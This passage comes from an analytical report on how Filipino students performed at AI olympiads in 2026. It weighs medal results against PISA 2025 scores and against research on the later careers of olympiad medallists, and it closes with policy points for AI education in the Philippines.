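Training is another likely cause. Ateneo BUILD kept training students after NEOAI, and those who had started with the least knowledge had the most to gain. By August the IOAI team had also worked through the at-home tasks, which are the basis for part of IOAI's first day. This preparation could help explain how two students from outside NEOAI's top 100 won medals at a harder contest.

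The working conditions also changed, from remote participation in May to a supervised room in June and a contest hall in August. Any of these changes could have helped one student and hindered another, and there is no way to separate their effects using the published results.

Kazakh students' results also swung widely between contests. Four of them took part in the Central European olympiad in July, three weeks before the contest in Astana. DKNews.kz's *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad* reports that they won one gold, two silvers and a bronze. In August, DKNews.kz reported, the July gold medallist won silver and the bronze medallist won gold. One July silver medallist came second in the world, and the other won bronze. All four won medals both times, but their order in July did not predict their order in August well.

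A medal is better evidence about a student than the lack of one. The three bronze medallists in Astana each had to outperform at least half of a selected field over twelve hours, which is difficult to do by chance. A low rank may only mean that two tasks went badly. Results for a whole delegation are steadier because individual luck partly cancels out. Even so, the average place of eight random contestants at APOAI would typically be 12 or 13 places away from 65th, the middle of the field, so the Philippines' exact match with it was partly chance.

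### Whether NEOAI's order of countries held up

Russia, Romania and Cyprus, which also had students at NEOAI, are included for comparison. Russia won seven golds and a bronze in Astana. Bursa's *Romanian students win gold at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three golds, two silvers and three bronzes for Romania. Cyprus won four bronzes and two honourable mentions on its debut, according to Politis' *Cyprus Wins Four Bronze Medals at International AI Olympiad* (2026). Each of these countries sent eight students and the Philippines sent four, so the last column shows medal points per student, with three points for a gold, two for a silver and one for a bronze.

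| Country | NEOAI place | Students at IOAI | Gold, silver, bronze | Points per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1st | 8 | 7, 0, 1 | 2.75 |
| Romania | 2nd | 8 | 3, 2, 3 | 2.00 |
| Philippines | 3rd | 4 | 0, 1, 3 | 1.25 |
| Cyprus | Below 3rd | 8 | 0, 0, 4 | 0.50 |

The order is the same as in May, and it stays the same when only each country's four best students are compared, which removes the penalty for sending a second team. Russia then has four golds, Romania three golds and a silver, the Philippines a silver and three bronzes, and Cyprus four bronzes. This narrows the Philippines' lead over Cyprus to one silver in place of a bronze. Cyprus began its courses in November 2025, before the first Philippine elimination round, but chose its eight students only after a summer camp in July.

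The Astana results also partly address the objection about delegation size. Russia's 60 on-site students could have accounted for much of its lead at NEOAI, but in Astana, when both countries had teams of eight, it still won more than twice as many golds as Romania. NEOAI had also served Russia well as a trial, since all eight members of the team that AI Alliance announced in May won medals. The Philippines had only four students in Astana, but they did better against the field than its twelve had at NEOAI.

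The gap to the top two remained wide. Russia and Romania together won ten of the 37 golds, and the Philippines won none. Still, the Filipino silver medallist beat students from much stronger teams, finishing above one of the eight Russians and three of Singapore's medallists.

The Philippines' third place is less certain than the order of these four countries. Iran, Malaysia, Serbia and Mongolia also had students at NEOAI, and all four were on IOAI's list of registered countries at the end of June. Without a full official medal table, it is unclear whether any of them did better than the Philippines in Astana. If one did, the reason may be that it sent fewer or less experienced students to the optional contest in May.

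## What the result says about AI education in the Philippines

Ateneo ended its announcement, published by Asia Research News, by saying that the NEOAI result signals "a strong emerging foothold for the Philippines in international AI education" and shows the depth of the country's young talent. The performance of twelve contestants is limited evidence for such a broad claim. A country can train a few students very well while its schools teach most of the others badly, so the quality of teaching in ordinary schools needs separate evidence.

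The Philippines' best-trained students can compete in a strong field but are still well behind the Russians and Romanians. All four Filipinos who went to the world contest in August won medals, though none won gold. It is harder to judge how many other strong students the country has, because the twelve at NEOAI probably made up most of a pool of about fifteen finalists.

### What Filipino 15-year-olds can do

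The best recent measure of Filipino students in general is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tests 15-year-olds. *PH improves rank in int'l education assessment* (Gregorio, 2026) reports that Filipino students averaged 373 points in science, 371 in mathematics and 367 in reading in the 2025 round. The OECD averages were 482, 463 and 461, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. The OECD warns against mechanically converting gaps between countries into years of schooling, but students of this age typically gain about 20 points a year, and at that rate the science gap would equal more than five years.

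PISA's Level 2 is the point at which students can use what they know, for example to explain an everyday event or interpret simple data. In science, 32% of Filipino students reached it, compared with 74% across the OECD. Gregorio reported that only 21% reached it in mathematics, on which machine learning depends heavily.

These are still the country's best PISA results so far. Its averages rose by 16 to 20 points in three years, while the OECD averages in reading and mathematics fell. *Green shoots in global learning* (Kaffenberger, 2026) lists the Philippines as one of three countries with substantial improvements. President Marcos credited education reforms (Gita-Carlos, *PBBM hails PH's PISA gains, says education reforms bearing fruit*).

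Preparation for the test may explain part of the rise. The Philippine education department (DepEd) ran sessions on computer literacy, basic quantitative skills and critical thinking for the students selected for PISA, according to its *Accountability and advancement* (2025). Most Filipino students were not in the sample and may not have had the same help. But some of the improvement is probably real, because Filipino primary-school pupils also did better on a separate Southeast Asian test. The share in its higher mathematics bands rose from 17% in 2019 to 26% in 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *More Filipino learners reach higher math and reading proficiency but gaps persist* (2025).

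The improvement may not have reached all students equally. The Philippines was the only country in PISA 2025 where the reading gap between rich and poor students widened, according to *菲律賓是2025年國際學生評估項目中 唯一貧富學生閱讀成績差距擴大國家* (2026) in the Chinese-language Manila newspaper 菲律賓商报. The average rose by 20 points, so poorer students may also have improved, but by less.

The country's own test results are bleaker for the grades that olympiad contestants come from. In 2024, 19.56% of Grade 6 students were at least proficient, but only 1.36% of Grade 10 students and 0.4% of Grade 12 students were, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Most Filipino students fail to master basic skills*. The tests' standard is evidently much stricter than PISA's Level 2.

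### A better result with computers

PISA 2025 also included a new test of computational problem solving, which is closer to what AI contestants do. Students built and debugged simple programs, ran experiments on computer models and analysed the results. They could use tutorials, examples and feedback as they worked, so the test partly measured how well they learned something new.

Filipino students averaged 434, compared with an OECD average of 500. They scored over 30 points higher than students elsewhere with similar science results. Only five other education systems, including Malaysia and Brunei, matched that advantage.

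The table compares the Philippines with other countries that had students at NEOAI. Russia and Iran are missing from the PISA results.

| Country | NEOAI place | PISA science | Computational problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 2nd | 425 | 442 |
| Philippines | 3rd | 373 | 434 |
| Malaysia | Below 3rd | 419 | 484 |
| Serbia | Below 3rd | 429 | 437 |
| Mongolia | Below 3rd | 424 | 443 |
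| Cyprus | Below 3rd | 411 | 427 |

The Philippines has by far the lowest science score of the six, but in computational problem solving it is close to all of them except Malaysia, and its difference from Romania is not statistically significant. This is the most encouraging sign for AI education in the PISA results, because it comes from a national sample instead of a selected team. However, DepEd's computer-literacy sessions may have helped, and the tasks were far from training a neural network, since they used block-based programming, in which students assemble ready-made commands.

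Many students would have trouble going further at school. Some schools in the PISA sample were short of laptops or internet access, and DepEd gave them extra funds to run the test. Students at these schools could hardly practise there for an online AI contest. Neither the PISA scores nor the NEOAI result shows how many schools are in this position or how many teach AI. DepEd supported the four students who competed in Astana, but that doesn't mean it has put AI into the curriculum.

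### How a weak average can produce a strong team

The Philippines has done well at an olympiad before while its students overall performed poorly. In 2021, it placed 23rd of 107 countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), up from 43rd a year earlier, according to DOST-STII's *The Philippines bags six medals at the International Math Olympiad*. In the following year's PISA, it ranked sixth from the bottom in mathematics, and almost no Filipino students were top performers in science, according to OECD's *PISA 2022 Results* (2023).

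Even if "almost none" of the Philippines' students reach PISA's top science levels, which start at 633 points, there can still be plenty for an olympiad. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80, that threshold is 3.25 standard deviations above the Philippine average, and about 0.06% of students would reach it. That is roughly 1,000 students if 1.8 million Filipino 15-year-olds are in school. In Romania, with the same spread and a tenth as many students, about 0.47% would reach it, or roughly 840. The spreads and student numbers are assumptions, but they show how a large country with a low average can have as many excellent students as a smaller one with a higher average.

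Finding talented students is the harder job. In DOST-STII's *Pinoy international STEM Olympians honored by DOST officials*, the leader of the Philippine informatics team said that registration for the informatics olympiad had reached a record but was still rather low for such a large student population, and that talented students were very hard to reach.

A country can do well at AI olympiads even when the rest of its AI effort is weak, as Romania has. It finished fourth at IOAI 2026, ahead of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, according to The Next Web's *Romania beat far richer nations at the AI Olympiad* (2026). Yet it spends well under 1% of its national income on research and development, compared with over 2% across the EU, and its people have weak basic digital skills. The government shelved its best-known AI project, an "adviser" called ION, and political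 turmoil threatens a proposed AI computing centre worth up to €8 billion.

In The Next Web, the team's coordinator credited dedicated teachers and a long-established olympiad system, which made up for having less computing power than the leading teams. This is a better explanation than the article's own claim that the medals came from "talent alone". In Romania, at least half of the variation in science scores is between schools, compared with an OECD average of 31%. A country can produce excellent contestants from a few strong schools without the others improving much. Between 2022 and 2025, Romania's PISA averages fell by 16 points in reading and 9 in mathematics.

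The Philippines also relies heavily on selective and private schools, but its AI olympiad programme is new and has no comparable tradition. Romania's experience suggests that such a programme could win medals for decades without raising the national average.

### Does national income matter?

In its guide to running national olympiads, IOAI states as a "curious fact" that a country's GDP does not correlate with its performance at olympiads. This would be good news for the Philippines, but the evidence comes from olympiads in other subjects. A 2020 study of the informatics olympiad found that richer countries took part more often but did not rank higher. A 2024 study of the chemistry olympiad also found no link between income per person and rank.

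Both findings about rank cover only the countries that took part, so they are easy to misread. For example, every rich country might enter a contest, while only five of 20 poor countries do, the ones with good training programmes. Those five might do as well as the rich countries on average, even though a lack of money kept the other 15 away.

Something like this seems to happen at the IMO. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) reports that contestants from low-income countries scored slightly higher than others between 1981 and 2000, but many low-income countries sent no one. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but accounted for 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Their higher share of golds may mean that money also helps contestants win gold once they take part.

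The link with income is much clearer for ordinary schooling. Income per person is associated with 50% of the variation in countries' average PISA scores, according to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*. The Philippines can field a good team of four despite its low income, but low income makes it harder to teach millions of students.

### What olympiad results predict

The first IOAI took place only in 2024, so nobody yet knows what AI olympiad medallists go on to do, though research on older olympiads gives some idea.

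Agarwal and Gaule tracked all 4,710 people who competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. They matched them to databases of mathematics doctorates and publications, then compared contestants from the same country who competed in the same year. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the strongest predictors of these outcomes. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department.

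They then compared contestants who had the same score but came from countries with different incomes. Compared with contestants from high-income countries, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate, produced 34% fewer publications, and received 56% fewer citations. For lower-middle-income countries, the group to which the Philippines belonged in 2000, the publication gap was about 19%. These percentages come directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion would make the publication gaps about 29% and 18%.

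Closing the gaps would raise the contestants' total output of publications by about 10%. The estimate multiplies each income group's share of contestants by its gap:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10

The study doesn't establish why the gaps exist. Weaker universities and the need to earn money sooner are likely reasons. But contestants in poorer countries may also train harder for the olympiad, or enter it to get into university rather than out of love for mathematics, so the same score may not reflect the same talent or interest. Some of the contestants who didn't become mathematicians may also be doing valuable work in other fields.

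A later study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), matched more than 37,000 contestants from the mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology olympiads to the winners of 126 scientific prizes. Medallists were about ten times as likely to win one of these prizes as graduates of ten leading universities. Mathematics medallists were thirty times as likely, and informatics medallists ten times, while the study found almost no prizewinners from the chemistry and biology olympiads. A revised version (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) raises the overall figure to twenty times and the medallists' share of the most prestigious prizes from 5% to 10%.

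The informatics olympiad is probably the best guide to the AI olympiad, because both involve programming under time pressure. Among the top 100 scorers at the 2000 informatics olympiad, 46% later earned a doctorate, compared with 65% in mathematics. Many strong programmers may go straight into companies, so counts of doctorates and scientific prizes could leave out much of what they achieve. OpenAI's founding team, for example, included three former olympiad contestants.

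The differences between subjects are large, so AI medals may not predict as much as mathematics medals do. The studies also covered world contests, and most of their results are for medallists. A NEOAI rank is weaker evidence about a student's future, especially since several Filipinos' ranks changed so much within three months.

A medal does not seem to cause success by itself either. Agarwal and Gaule also compared IMO contestants who had just reached a medal threshold with those who had just missed it, and found that the higher medal did not increase their chance of earning a doctorate. This suggests that medals are mainly useful for identifying students who would benefit from a scholarship or a good teacher.

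### Where the medals lead

Ateneo, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi treat IOAI medals as evidence of merit in admissions and scholarship decisions, according to Asia Research News. That helps the four students who won medals in Astana. The others have NEOAI certificates, and some also have a medal from the Asia-Pacific contest, but Ateneo did not mention either award as a factor in these decisions.

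The Philippine government offers an automatic Merit Scholarship to medallists from nine accredited international olympiads, including those in mathematics and chemistry, according to Daily Guardian's *Championing Filipino Talent*. It is unclear whether the IOAI, in which the country first competed in 2026, has been added to the list. If it hasn't, adding it would be a cheap way to encourage medallists to study in the Philippines.

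Two of the three universities that Ateneo named are abroad, and the country may lose some of its best contestants to universities like these. The closest evidence is *From Medals to Momentum* (Lee, 2025), which compared IMO results and contestants' careers from the early 2000s to the 2020s, with the Philippines as one of six case studies. The Philippines rose from the bottom third of countries to the middle third. In countries that improved, later contestants were more likely to study abroad as undergraduates and to attend one of the world's top 100 universities. Lee does not report in the summary how many came back.

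Ambitious students have good reasons to leave. UNSW's *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians* (2022) reports that former contestants from Australia, a much richer country, said a doctorate at an elite American or British university offered more rigorous training and better job prospects. Research that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that IMO medallists were more productive if they moved to the United States, and that a lack of money kept many from studying where they wanted. Emigration can be good for the student and for science even when the home country loses a researcher or a teacher.

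The chance to study abroad may also benefit the home country by encouraging younger students to work harder on their skills, as the organisers of a programme for talented students argue in the Center for Global Development's *Big Idea*. The argument is plausible, but their evidence, increased interest in their own preparatory courses, doesn't show that students learned more or that those who left came back. Romania has an olympiad tradition and trains many computing graduates, but it has persistent trouble keeping them.

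### From a small programme to a wider one

The organisers' best argument is that an olympiad can teach far more students than it selects. IOAI calls AI literacy the most important social aim of a national contest. The opening tests in its model contest also serve as a first lesson in AI, and students can take them on a phone. The test results also show organisers what students know, which could help in a country where schools have little suitable material on AI.

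IOAI's example is Brazil's mathematics olympiad for public schools, which has more than 18 million participants a year. There is some evidence that its awards also affect students who don't win them. A 2019 study described by Agarwal and colleagues compared students just above and below the cut-off for an honourable mention. The award raised the winners' confidence and that of their schoolmates.

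This effect depends on reaching many schools. None of the NEOAI delegates came from an ordinary public high school, and without registration figures it is unclear how many such schools IOAI PH's first round reached.

The programme's executive director, Martin Gomez, described the Astana medals as a baseline for what Filipino students can do with "structured training, corporate backing, and national support", Asia Research News reported. The medals are a reasonable baseline for a selected team, but a baseline for AI education would need to measure how many students enter from ordinary public schools, how many have a computer to use, and how much they know before and after the first round.

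Agarwal, writing for the IMF (2025), recommended following olympiad students over time to see whether scholarships and mentoring change their lives. He warned that without such data, funders may pay for programmes that seem promising but achieve little. He also said methods that succeed in a technologically advanced city may fail in a community with few teachers and unreliable electricity. IOAI PH could start with the thirteen students who competed internationally in 2026, but it would learn more about its wider effect by also following those eliminated in the first round.
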